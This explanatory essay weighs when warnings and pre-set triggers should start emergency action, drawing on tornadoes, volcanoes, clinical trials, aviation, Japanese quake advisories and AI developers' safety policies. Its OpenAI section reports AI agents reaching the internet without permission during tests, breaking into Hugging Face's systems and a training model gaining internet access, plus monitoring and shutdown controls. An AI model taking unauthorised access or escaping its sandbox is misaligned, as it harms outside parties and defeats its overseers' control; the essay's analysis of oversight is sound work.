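Suppose a region has 100 weak storms, each with a 10 per cent chance of a tornado, and 20 strong storms, each with a 50 per cent chance. Sheltering does the population 1 unit of harm per storm, and a tornado that catches everyone unprepared does 20. The action threshold is therefore 1/20, or 5 per cent. Both kinds of storm exceed it, so forecasters should apparently warn of every storm.

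| | Warn of all 120 storms | Warn of the 20 strong storms |
|---|---|---|
| **Tornadoes with a warning** | 20 | 10 |
| **Share of warnings that are false** | 83% | 50% |
| **Net benefit if everyone obeys** | 280 | 180 |
| **Net benefit if 90% obey** | 252 | 162 |
| **Net benefit if 50% obey** | 140 | 90 |

If 90 per cent of people obey when half of the warnings are false, and only 50 per cent obey when 83 per cent are false, the forecasters should warn only of the strong storms, because 162 is more than 140. Warning of every storm becomes the worse policy once obedience under it falls below about 58 per cent. The estimate from Trainor and colleagues implies a much smaller fall, from 90 to about 82 per cent, so warning of every storm would still be better. They also estimated a stronger effect on sheltering in particular, which would reduce the figure to roughly 64 per cent, but warning of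 every storm would still be slightly better. These estimates are rough, but they don't support withholding warnings in this example.

For a single decision, lost trust can be treated as an extra cost D that the town pays only if the alarm turns out to be false. Evacuating then costs C + (1 − p) × D on average and staying costs p × L, so evacuation is better when

p > (C + D) / (L + D).

In the town below the volcano, a swarm raises the probability of an eruption to 2 per cent, at which evacuating has a net benefit of 180 million dollars. If a false alarm now leads half of the residents to ignore the next such warning, the lost future benefit, D, is 90 million dollars. The threshold for evacuating then rises from 0.5 to about 1.2 per cent, so the town should still evacuate. If half of them ignored the next ten warnings, D would be 900 million dollars and the threshold about 7.4 per cent, so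 the town should not evacuate. Swarms occur about once every two years, so those residents would have to keep ignoring warnings for about twenty years.

A higher threshold also leads to more misses, which can reduce trust too. Trainor and colleagues cite a study that linked both false alarms and missed tornadoes to lower trust in the US National Weather Service. Simmons and Sutter concluded from their casualty figures that the service could not save lives by accepting more misses to reduce false alarms, or the reverse. Explaining false alarms and giving probabilities are safer ways to protect trust, because neither requires withholding a warning. Mackie compares a well-made warning to fire insurance, which is not a mistake just because the house doesn't burn down.

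### When a prevented disaster looks like a false alarm

Some alarms seem false because people acted on them, an effect often called the preparedness paradox. In 2014, Tufekci cited an official American projection that there could be a million Ebola cases within months. The projection assumed that nobody would do more to stop the epidemic, so the actual figure of about 30,000 does not refute it.

The more effective an action is at preventing a disaster, the less people can learn from the disaster's absence about whether the danger was real. Suppose there was a 50 per cent chance that a disaster was coming. If people did nothing and it didn't come, the danger was not real. If they took action that would have stopped nine out of ten such disasters, and none came, the probability that the danger was real falls only to 47 per cent. If the action would have stopped one in five, the probability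 falls to 17 per cent.

This gives people who raise false alarms an easy excuse, since they can always claim that their warning saved everyone. We can test that claim by asking whether the action came early enough to have worked. The United States built eleven Ebola treatment centres in Liberia, and nine of them never treated an Ebola patient because the epidemic was already fading when they opened. Those centres can't have stopped the epidemic, but safer burials and the isolation of sick people, which Liberians had begun earlier, are much more likely to have done so.

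Another test is to look at places that did less about a warning. Before the year 2000, many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting them. Clarke recalls that the official in charge of the American effort came to worry more about people overreacting than about machines failing. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, even in countries such as Italy that had spent far less on repairs, which suggests that some of the money was wasted. But Italian companies also benefited from the alarm, because they used a good deal of foreign software that programmers elsewhere had already repaired.

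## Should the trigger for emergency action be fixed in advance?

A trigger is a condition, stated beforehand, that is meant to start emergency action when it occurs. The town below the volcano could decide while the volcano is quiet that everyone will evacuate if an earthquake swarm begins, or it could let whoever is mayor at the time decide. Doctors, airlines and AI companies have all tried setting triggers, with very different results.

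### Deciding before the pressure starts

When a flight crew sees a storm over the runway, they are often late, tired and minutes from landing, which can tempt them to stretch a safety limit. An airline that sets the limit months earlier isn't under that pressure. Fixing the trigger in advance also saves time. If leaders need two weeks to agree on an evacuation that takes one week, agreeing beforehand on when to evacuate cuts the lead time from three weeks to little more than one.

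The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave another reason for committing in advance in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Suppose a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain and announces that it will not build dams there. If people move in anyway, protecting them becomes worth the cost, so the government builds the dams. People who expect this will move in despite the announcement. The announcement works only if the government can't go back on it. Similarly, a company's promise to stop a dangerous project at a certain point has little effect on its engineers and rivals if they expect it to reconsider.

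A fixed rule ignores whatever its writers did not think of. Suppose the town has 100 earthquake swarms over the centuries, with an average eruption risk of 2 per cent each. Leaving every time costs 100 × 60 million, or 6 billion dollars. Suppose also that a good volcanologist could tell on the day that half of the swarms carry a risk of 3.8 per cent and the other half only 0.2 per cent. Leaving only for the dangerous half would cost 3 billion in evacuations and 1.2 billion in expected losses, a saving of 1.8 billion. But each time the mayor gives in to pressure and stays during a dangerous swarm, the town faces an expected loss of 456 million instead of a 60 million evacuation bill. If she does this in more than about one dangerous swarm in eleven, leaving every time is cheaper. The town could do better still by writing the volcanologist's test into the trigger, if someone thinks of the test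 in advance.

### How triggers go wrong

A trigger fixed in advance can measure the wrong thing. In 2017 the World Bank sold bonds that would release money for poor countries if an epidemic met a list of conditions. An Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, but the bonds paid nothing because the conditions also required at least 20 deaths in a second country. The bonds paid about $196 million for Covid-19, but only in April 2020, when the virus had already reached most of the world. The conditions were strict because investors would not have bought bonds that paid out whenever an official judged the situation alarming. Each condition helped prevent disputes about when to pay, but also made the bonds more likely to miss an epidemic.

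People can also game a trigger or abandon it when it would force them to act. Euro countries agreed to keep their budget deficits below 3 per cent of national output, but Greece reported deficits far smaller than its real ones. When France and Germany broke the limit, the finance ministers suspended the penalty procedure against both in November 2003. The space shuttle's original standard allowed no damage to the O-rings and could have served as a trigger for grounding it. But the engineers who found the damage also decided what it meant, and they loosened the limit each time.

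### When a clinical trial stops early

Medical researchers have worked out the statistics of triggers more fully than anyone else. In a typical trial, some patients get a new drug and others get a placebo. If the drug is saving lives, it is wrong to keep giving people the placebo, and if it is killing people, the trial must stop. Researchers therefore want to check the results before the trial ends.

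Every extra look at a trial's data adds another chance of a false alarm, which here means stopping because of an effect that doesn't exist. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5 per cent of the time. *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (Armitage, McPherson and Rowe, 1969) calculates how often false alarms occur if researchers repeat that test as data accumulate and stop at the first significant result. With five equally spaced looks, a drug with no effect will seem helpful or harmful enough to stop the trial about 14 per cent of the time. Five tests on separate groups of patients would give 1 − 0.95^5, or 23 per cent. The rate for repeated looks is lower because each look includes all the earlier patients. It rises to 19 per cent with ten looks and approaches 100 per cent as the number of looks grows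 without limit.

The Coronary Drug Project, an American trial of heart drugs that began in the 1960s, shows the danger of acting on early results. At several early checks of the data, the death rate was lower among patients on the drug clofibrate than among those on the placebo, and the difference was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The monitoring committee let the trial continue, and by the end the two death rates were almost the same.

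Statisticians correct for repeated looks at the data by requiring stronger evidence at each look. Suppose researchers match patients in 500 pairs, give one patient in each pair the drug, and record who does better. The drug's lead is the number of pairs it wins minus the number it loses. If the drug does nothing, the lead is typically about the square root of the number of pairs, so it is around 10 after 100 pairs and 22 after 500. The table shows how large a lead, in either direction, would stop the trial under three rules.

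| Pairs so far | Ordinary 5% test | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 26 | 46 |
| 200 | 28 | 36 | 46 |
| 300 | 34 | 42 | 46 |
| 400 | 40 | 50 | 46 |
| 500 | 44 | 54 | 46 |
| **Chance of a false alarm** | 14% | 5% | 5% |

Stuart Pocock proposed in 1977 that researchers apply the same, stricter significance test at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's *A Multiple Testing Procedure for Clinical Trials* (1979) gives the boundary in the last column, which in this example is the same lead at every look. After 100 pairs, the drug has to win 73 to 27 to stop the trial, which would be very unlikely if the drug were useless. At the end it needs 273 to 227, barely more than the 272 to 228 that a single test would require. O'Brien–Fleming boundaries are popular because a trial with five looks needs only about 3 per cent more patients than one with a single test. Pocock's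 rule needs about a fifth more, but it stops the trial sooner if the drug works very well.

Even with a sound stopping boundary, a trial that stops early tends to exaggerate the benefit, because it is more likely to stop when chance has made the drug look better than it is. Bassler and colleagues (2010) compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 others on the same questions. If a treatment cut deaths by 20 per cent in the longer trials, the cut in the shortened ones would typically be about 43 per cent. The difference was largest in small trials.

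Researchers who have spent years on a drug are poorly suited to apply the boundary, so large trials usually have an independent monitoring board of doctors and statisticians. Its members have no stake in the drug, and they see the results for each group, which the investigators do not. They treat the boundary as a guide, because a formula for deaths can't account for a surprising side effect or news from another trial. The board advises the trial's sponsor, who formally decides and almost always follows a recommendation to stop for harm.

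The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows what such a board can do. Heart-attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and doctors were already prescribing drugs to suppress the irregular beats. The researchers had planned mainly to test for benefit, and the board added a stopping threshold for harm. In April 1989 it recommended stopping two of the drugs. After ten months on average, 56 of 730 patients taking them had died, compared with 22 of 725 on the placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats but made death more likely, so they would have looked successful under a trigger based on heartbeats.

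### The go-around rule

Airline pilots have a trigger that is simpler to apply than a statistical boundary. The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent research body, published standard criteria for a stabilised approach in 2000, and most airlines use some version of them. By 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud, or 500 feet in clear weather, the aircraft should meet these conditions:

- It is on the correct path and needs only small corrections.
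- Its wheels and flaps are set for landing, and the checklists are complete.
- It is flying no slower than the reference speed for landing and no more than 20 knots faster.
- It is descending at no more than 1,000 feet a minute, with suitable engine power.

If the approach fails any of these criteria, or stops meeting them lower down, the crew should go around, which means climbing away and trying again. The rule leaves no room for judgement, and crews hardly ever follow it. The foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) reports that 3.5 to 4 per cent of approaches are unstable and that crews land anyway in about 97 per cent of those cases. At those rates, a pilot who makes 200 landings a year would have seven or eight unstable approaches in that time, but would go around from one only about once every four or five years.

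The foundation surveyed more than 2,000 pilots to find out why. Those who had continued an unstable approach reported being less aware of how the flight was developing and discussing it less with the other pilot. They thought the criteria were unrealistically strict and expected little disapproval from their managers. They were explaining their own decisions, which had turned out well, so their answers may be partly excuses. But they also had a real reason to hesitate, because crews rarely practise a go-around with all engines working, and about one in ten go-around reports describes a hazardous outcome, such as running low on fuel.

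Ignoring the rule can feel reasonable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one flight in a million ends in a landing accident, half of those accidents follow unstable approaches, and 3.5 per cent of approaches are unstable. An unstable approach then has a 1 in 70,000 chance of an accident. That is nearly 28 times the risk of a stable one, but a pilot could continue every time for a whole career and probably never have an accident. If a go-around costs 2,000 dollars and eliminates that risk, it is worthwhile on average only if an accident would cost more than 140 million dollars. A crew that is 22 knots too fast on a long, dry runway may therefore be right to land. A crew with several problems at once is in much more danger, but the rule requires both crews to go around, and pilots who learn to ignore it in mild cases may also ignore it in serious ones.

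Asiana Airlines Flight 214 approached San Francisco in clear weather in July 2013. At 500 feet the aircraft was descending too fast with its engines idling, so a rule set in advance called for the crew to abandon the landing. They continued and tried to climb away only below 100 feet, too late to avoid hitting the sea wall. Three of the 307 people on board died.

Blajev and Curtis recommended moving the compulsory decision down to about 300 feet and keeping earlier checks as warnings. The lower height gives pilots more time to correct a small problem, and they may be more willing to follow a rule they consider realistic. But it also leaves less height for a late go-around, so the change helps only if compliance improves a good deal.

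### Anthropic's abandoned pledge

AI companies began to adopt triggers in 2023. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes policies in which developers commit to safety measures if their models cross specific thresholds of dangerous capability. A typical threshold is the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, many of these policies also include conditions for halting development.

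Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an early version of such a trigger in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons. Its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but American politics moved towards competitiveness instead. Finally, one company might be unable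 to provide the protections needed at the highest levels. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one developer paused and others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic still commits to delaying in two cases. It will delay if it is clearly ahead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong protections and its own are worse. A later update (Anthropic, 2026) makes explicit that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is right.

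Critics thought Anthropic had removed its trigger just when it was about to matter. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as replacing a binary trigger with flexible responses, which a board member preferred to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Odysseus had himself tied to the mast because he wanted to hear the Sirens and expected that, once he did, he would find good reasons to steer towards them.

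The argument about rivals is the best of Anthropic's reasons, because a company that stops alone removes much less of the danger than a joint stop would. However, Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears has not yet arisen. It could have kept the pledge and stated in advance what evidence about rivals would release it from that commitment. The ambiguity of the thresholds is a weaker reason, because a policy can treat a threshold as crossed whenever the company can't rule out that it has been. Anthropic had added protections in such cases.

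The older policy had also been less rigid than it looked. In 2024 Anthropic admitted finishing one round of tests three days late, and then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that rushed tests were worse. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter protections, it narrowed the list of insiders those protections had to stop. Each change may have been sensible, but Anthropic was rewriting a standard that it had to meet itself.

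### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, stopped some of its work several times in 2026. The table takes the dates mainly from its own statements.

| Sign | Time before action | What stopped | What resumed | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May: a team saw AI agents using the internet without permission | About six weeks, until a security response on 5 July | Security tests, during repairs | The tests, around 8 July | An outage on 4 July |
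| 19 July: a security alert | Same day | The tests, then research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Work that met new controls, case by case | Incident |
| 6 August: OpenAI could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in its Astra model | One day | Astra work that did not meet stricter controls | Some work by 18 August, more later | Written threshold |
| July and August: both of the above | Not stated | Two weeks of training on models meant for release; the largest planned training run | The large run on 28 August; some small runs still on hold on 1 September | Both |
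| 20 September: a model in training got limited internet access | Same day, going by the stated 11 days | Training and internal use of the most capable models | Both on 1 October | Incident |

An OpenAI team saw unauthorised internet access in May, but nobody had made that a trigger for stopping the tests, so the observation did not lead to a decision. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who dealt with an outage in July did not know the significance of what the team had seen. They made repairs and restarted the tests, and within days the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI began stopping the test runs about eight weeks after the first sign, and three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack.

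The written threshold led to faster action. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates the conclusion about Astra to the night before the announcement, after a few days of test results. A model counts as Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for such a model even during development, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the slowdown. The comparison with May makes the threshold look a little better than it should, because the response time for Astra is measured from OpenAI's conclusion, and nobody knows when the model first had the ability. But OpenAI did act when it could not rule out a Critical rating, instead of waiting for certainty, and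 it confirmed the rating three weeks later.

The threshold would not have prevented the July attack. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, one level below Critical, and Astra was not involved. The framework measured what a model could do in tests, but the harm came from what less capable models did while OpenAI tested them with reduced safeguards.

The cause of the two-week training pause is harder to establish. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack, and that the framework had committed the company to a pause once a model was Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) likewise describes a broader tightening of standards. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) places the pause after the attack and says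 the company used it to strengthen its training systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions both events. The threshold gave the company a reason to pause that it had written down years earlier, and the attack probably made that reason much harder to dispute.

In August OpenAI also adopted a trigger for behaviour. If its monitoring system raises a highest-priority alert and staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule favours stopping when there is doubt, whereas the engineers on the eve of the Challenger launch felt they had to prove the danger. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

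The September pause went further than that rule, because OpenAI stopped its most capable models in general, not only the affected run. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, dates the incident to 20 September, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that training and internal use resumed on 1 October. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. On 18 November OpenAI described a control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This control would not have shortened the delay in May, which came before anyone had made a decision.

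*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had also paused some advanced training. The pause came half a year after the company gave up its pledge, which is evidence that a company can stop without a binding trigger. That evidence is limited, because the two companies' pauses were short or partial and came when hacking by AI agents was already in the news. They do not show what either company would do if stopping meant falling a year behind a rival.

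### Who decides, who checks and what a breach costs

| | Who decides | Who checks | What carrying on past the trigger costs the decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clinical trials** | The sponsor, advised by an independent board | The board, during the trial; regulators and ethics committees | Possible loss of approval, lawsuits |
| **Airline approaches** | The pilots | The airline, from flight data, after landing | Usually nothing, unless the landing goes wrong |
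| **AI developers** | The company's leaders | Its own board; outside reviewers in some cases | Criticism, and in California a fine |

Pilots ignore their trigger 97 per cent of the time even though a bad landing would endanger them too, so self-preservation is evidently not enough when breaches are nearly always harmless. Clinical trials have a better record, largely because the people who review the results did not develop the drug and lose nothing if it fails. It is also easier to tell when a trial's trigger has been met, because the reviewers can count deaths in two similar groups. An AI company has to judge from tests whether a model could cause a kind of disaster that has never happened.

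At OpenAI, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an official responsible for the policy decide. They need approval from the board and a separate trust only if their case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals are dangerous anyway. All these people work for or oversee a company that loses money and falls behind rivals if it stops. The government has little part in the decision. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily informed the government of the Astra delay.

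Zhang and colleagues explain that California has required large AI developers since January 2026 to publish a safety framework and follow it. The penalty for a violation is at most a million dollars, which is little to companies of this size. A developer can also change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons, so the law punishes a company for ignoring its trigger but not for rewriting it. Legislators could fix the trigger themselves, but they would have little evidence to go on, because a regulator has to commit before anyone knows how productive safety research will be, as Gan's model of pauses assumes. A trigger that binds every company would also remove the argument that one company can't stop while its rivals continue, which is why the AI employees who signed the open letter of July 2026 asked for ways to slow down together.

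Outside checks on AI companies still mostly come late. Under Anthropic's policy, external reviewers receive a risk report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment, though the company hopes to have them review it before the board. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its trust the power to request such reviews and approve the choice of reviewers. In a pilot review at OpenAI, the research groups METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in the internal system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the groups it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards. They had not verified the fixes by 22 October, three weeks after training had resumed. Such reviews are more like an airline studying flight data after landing than a monitoring board reading a trial's results while it can still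 stop the trial.

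## What lies between carrying on and full emergency, and when should an emergency end?

A town below a restless volcano can take steps short of evacuating everyone, such as testing its sirens, paying someone to watch the mountain at night, or moving only the people in the most dangerous streets. Each step has a different cost and prevents a different share of the loss, so each has its own action threshold.

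Suppose 4,000 of the 20,000 residents live in a valley that the hot flows would follow, and they would bear $7.2 billion of the $12 billion loss. Evacuation costs $3,000 per person, wherever they live.

| Step | Cost | Loss avoided if the volcano erupts | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the sirens and watch the volcano at night for a month | $0.1 million | $600 million | 0.017% |
| Evacuate the valley | $12 million | $7.2 billion | 0.17% |
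| Evacuate everyone else | $48 million | $4.8 billion | 1% |

When the risk is at its base rate of 0.1 per cent a month, the town should keep up the night watch and do nothing more. At 0.5 per cent, which would be the threshold for evacuating if everyone had to move together, it should evacuate only the valley. If an earthquake swarm raises the risk to 2 per cent, everyone should leave.

Cheap steps can also make evacuation less urgent. Sirens and a marked path, which Armero lacked in 1985, might let half of the people outside the valley escape after an eruption had begun. Evacuating them beforehand would then avoid only 2.4 billion dollars of losses, and the threshold for moving them would rise from 1 to 2 per cent.

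### Paying for time

Preparation can also shorten the time an evacuation takes. Suppose this volcano never erupts in the first three days of a swarm, and evacuating along the town's only road takes three days. The town then has to start leaving as soon as a swarm begins, which costs 60 million dollars each time. For 1 million dollars, it could hire buses and hold drills that cut the evacuation to two days. It could then spend the first day of a swarm on the gas test and leave only if the result is positive.

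With the test, the expected cost of a swarm is about 31 million dollars instead of 60 million, so the buses save 29 million. The town has to pay for them before it knows whether it will need them, which is worthwhile if the chance of a swarm while the preparations last is above 1 in 29, or about 3.4 per cent. Swarms occur about once every two years, so even preparations that last a single year are well worth paying for. But if the buses saved only half a day and the test took a full day, the town would still have to leave before it had the result.

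### Japan's earthquake advisories

Japan has graded responses for the Nankai Trough, a zone off its southern coast where one plate of the Earth's crust pushes under another. Great earthquakes there sometimes come in pairs. According to the Japan Meteorological Agency's leaflet for residents, *Nankai Trough Earthquake* (2025), the second earthquake came about 32 hours after the first in 1854 and about two years after the first in the 1940s.

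Fukushima (2024) explains in *On the alert issued on 8 August 2024 against Nankai megathrust earthquakes* that the Japanese government introduced two levels of warning in 2019, with criteria fixed in advance. After an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more on the plate boundary, officials issue an alert, and people who could not escape a tsunami in time leave home for a week. After an earthquake between magnitude 7 and 8, officials issue an advisory, and residents check their preparations and carry on.

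Japan issued its first mega-earthquake advisory on 8 August 2024, about two and a half hours after an earthquake of magnitude 7.1. The seismologist Naoshi Hirata put the chance of a larger earthquake in the following week at about one in several hundred, according to Science News' *Why Japan issued its first-ever mega-earthquake alert*. The usual long-run estimate at the time, about 70 per cent in thirty years, works out to roughly 1 in 1,300 a week, so the danger was several times higher than normal but still low.

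A similar system has covered the coasts of Hokkaido and Sanriku, in the north-east, since December 2022. Officials issued its first advisory on 9 December 2025, a few hours after an earthquake of magnitude 7.5. The Japan News' *Japan Authorities Urge Vigilance After ‘Subsequent Quake Advisory’* (2025) reports that the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more within a week had risen from about 0.1 to about 1 per cent. Nobody had to leave in advance, but Prime Minister Takaichi asked people to check their evacuation routes, secure their furniture and be ready to leave at once, "while continuing your socioeconomic activities" (Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Press Conference by Prime Minister TAKAICHI Sanae* (2025)).

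Officials issued a second north-eastern advisory on 20 April 2026 with the same two probabilities, as Associated Press' *Earthquake sets off brief tsunami alert and a megaquake advisory* (2026) reports. They lifted the advisory a week later, according to Jiji Press' *Quake Advisory Lifted 1 Week after Major Temblor off Northeastern Japan* (2026). Two false alarms in a row were likely at those odds.

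The advisories can warn of only a small share of great earthquakes. In the north-east, officials expect to issue one about every two years, or 100 in two centuries. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being followed by a great earthquake, about one of the 100 would be. But a risk of 0.1 per cent a week means about ten great earthquakes in that time, so roughly nine in ten would strike without an advisory. What people do in ordinary weeks therefore matters more than what they do in an advisory week.

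### How people responded

Shinya Yasumoto, a disaster researcher at the University of Tokyo, surveyed 9,400 people across Japan just after the August 2024 advisory. In *令和６年８月の南海トラフ地震臨時情報発表に伴う住民の反応と課題* (2026), Yasumoto reports that 81 per cent had heard of the advisory. Of those, only 16 per cent had checked their food and water, and 7 per cent had checked that their furniture could not fall over. In the areas most at risk, the figures were 21 and 9 per cent.

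A second survey in November found that the people who acted were mostly those who had already prepared. In the areas at risk, 35 per cent of those who already stored water for disasters bought more, while 10 per cent of those who had none bought some. Fewer than 4 per cent of people with unsecured furniture secured it.

Many people changed their holidays instead, although the government had asked them not to. Of 598 people with trips planned for the advisory week, 36 per cent changed or cancelled them. People going to prefectures outside the danger area cancelled almost as often as those going to prefectures inside it. In western Kochi alone, at least 9,400 hotel guests cancelled, at a cost of about 140 million yen (948,000 dollars), NDTV reported. Shoppers hoarded supplies and some railways slowed or stopped their trains, according to Jiji Press' *南海トラフ情報、発信検証へ 政府「過剰反応招いた」* (2024). Some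 officials thought the prime minister had contributed to the reaction by cancelling a foreign trip at the last minute.

Local governments mostly kept to the lower level. Of the 571 municipalities surveyed in the Cabinet Office's *南海トラフ地震臨時情報を受けての防災対応に関するアンケート結果* (2024), 5 had issued evacuation notices, 30 had opened shelters and 37 had cancelled or postponed events.

A middle level of response is harder to explain than an order to leave. About three in ten people in Yasumoto's November survey wondered whether it was all right to live as usual, and about a quarter did not know exactly what to do. In the north-east in December 2025, 28 per cent of those in the affected area who had heard the advisory checked their supplies, and 16 per cent checked their furniture. Officials had improved their instructions by then, but many of these people had also just felt a strong earthquake, so the better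 instructions may not be why they made these checks.

The same advisory can justify different steps for two neighbours. Suppose a week elsewhere costs 700 dollars and saving a life is worth 1 million dollars. An elderly woman on the shore, who would have a 50 per cent chance of dying if a tsunami came, should leave if the chance of a tsunami is above 0.14 per cent. For a neighbour uphill with a 1 per cent chance of dying, the threshold is 7 per cent. The official 1 per cent covers great earthquakes anywhere along two long trenches. If one in five of those would send a deadly wave to this town, the chance of one there is 0.2 per cent. That is above the woman's threshold but below her neighbour's, so only she has a reason to stay with relatives inland for the week. Officials reserve the advice to leave in advance for the higher level, but families can make this calculation themselves.

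### Making a vaccine and giving it

In early 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught a type of influenza virus that normally infects pigs. One died, and blood tests suggested that more than 200 had caught it. Scientists thought the virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. On 24 March, President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. Some of the experts involved had privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2 and 20 per cent.

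Vaccination began in October and reached about 40 million people, but no epidemic came. Officials stopped the programme in December after reports of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can cause paralysis. Later studies estimated about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 400 in all.

The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg reviewed the programme for the government in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). They criticised officials for deciding in March both to make the vaccine and to give it. Manufacturers had to start in the spring because growing influenza vaccine in hens' eggs takes months, but the decision to give it could have waited, since nobody could be vaccinated before the autumn. Officials also had not stated what evidence would make them reconsider.

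By September there was such evidence. The southern hemisphere's winter had passed without a swine flu outbreak, and the virus had not spread beyond Fort Dix. Suppose the chance of a pandemic was 10 per cent in March, and a coming pandemic had a 70 per cent chance of appearing by September. Since none had appeared, the chance would have fallen to about 3 per cent.

Supporters of immediate vaccination argued that influenza could cross the country faster than health workers could give injections, so stockpiled vaccine would reach people too late. That argument is stronger than the programme's reputation suggests. If a pandemic would kill one in 2,000 people, and a stockpile could save only half as many people as early injections, then even at a 3 per cent chance of a pandemic, early injections would save about 300 more lives on average among 40 million people, many more than the few dozen who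 probably died of the side effect. The comparison leaves out the money and the lost trust, and the numbers are guesses, but officials reviewing the programme in September could reasonably have decided to continue it, perhaps only for the old and the sick. Neustadt and Fineberg were still right that officials should have planned a review.

### Should you leave the city?

In February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine and put its nuclear forces on higher alert, and some people in Western cities wondered whether to move out. In March Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records in prediction contests, published an estimate of the risk to London. They put the chance of a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO in the next month at 0.067 per cent, and the chance that London would be hit if one happened at 18 per cent. After allowing for people who would escape or survive, they estimated the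 risk of death at 24 in a million.

For someone with fifty years left to live, that risk shortens life by about ten hours on average. The forecasters advised against leaving, because most people would lose more time than that to missed work and disruption if they went away for a month. Their individual estimates of the life lost by staying ranged from less than a minute to about two days. J. Peter Scoblic, an expert on nuclear strategy who reviewed the forecast, thought an exchange was about ten times as likely as the forecasters did. On his estimate, staying would shorten life by about four days on average, and someone who could work just as well from a friend's house in the country should go.

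In October, with Russia losing ground and threatening to use nuclear weapons, the group raised its estimate, putting the chance of a strike on London in the next one to three months at about 0.02 per cent. It guessed that readers who stayed would lose between 2 and 300 hours on average. That range was too wide for most people to decide whether to leave, but the forecasters also advised leaving if Russia used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. That plan would work only if people had time to get out afterwards, when many others would be on the same roads. Agreeing beforehand on where to stay takes almost no effort and shortens the time needed to leave.

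### An emergency that may last for decades

Dangers from artificial intelligence may last for years or decades, so people who treat them as an emergency can't simply suspend normal life until they pass. In *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* (2022), Anna Salamon, who helped found an organisation that teaches reasoning skills, addressed acquaintances who had put parts of their lives on hold because of AI.

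Her first principle is that the time scale matters. People can get more done for a while by skipping sleep, exercise or meals, or by running up debts, but this leaves them worse off later. If working through the night gains eight hours but loses twelve over the following week, it makes sense before a deadline tomorrow but is wasteful over a year. She concluded that life should look mostly normal in a long emergency.

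Her other principle is that the right response depends on how well people know the remedy. Someone who will lose her home unless she pays the mortgage may be right to work long hours at a dull job. When nobody knows what would help, health, friendships and broad knowledge are more likely to be useful than whatever people would sacrifice them for. Salamon thought that people had only a poor understanding of how to make AI safe, and this influenced her advice more than the time scale did.

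She added that an emergency can also wake people up and free them from habits they never chose. People can tell the difference by checking whether they are building their long-term abilities or using them up.

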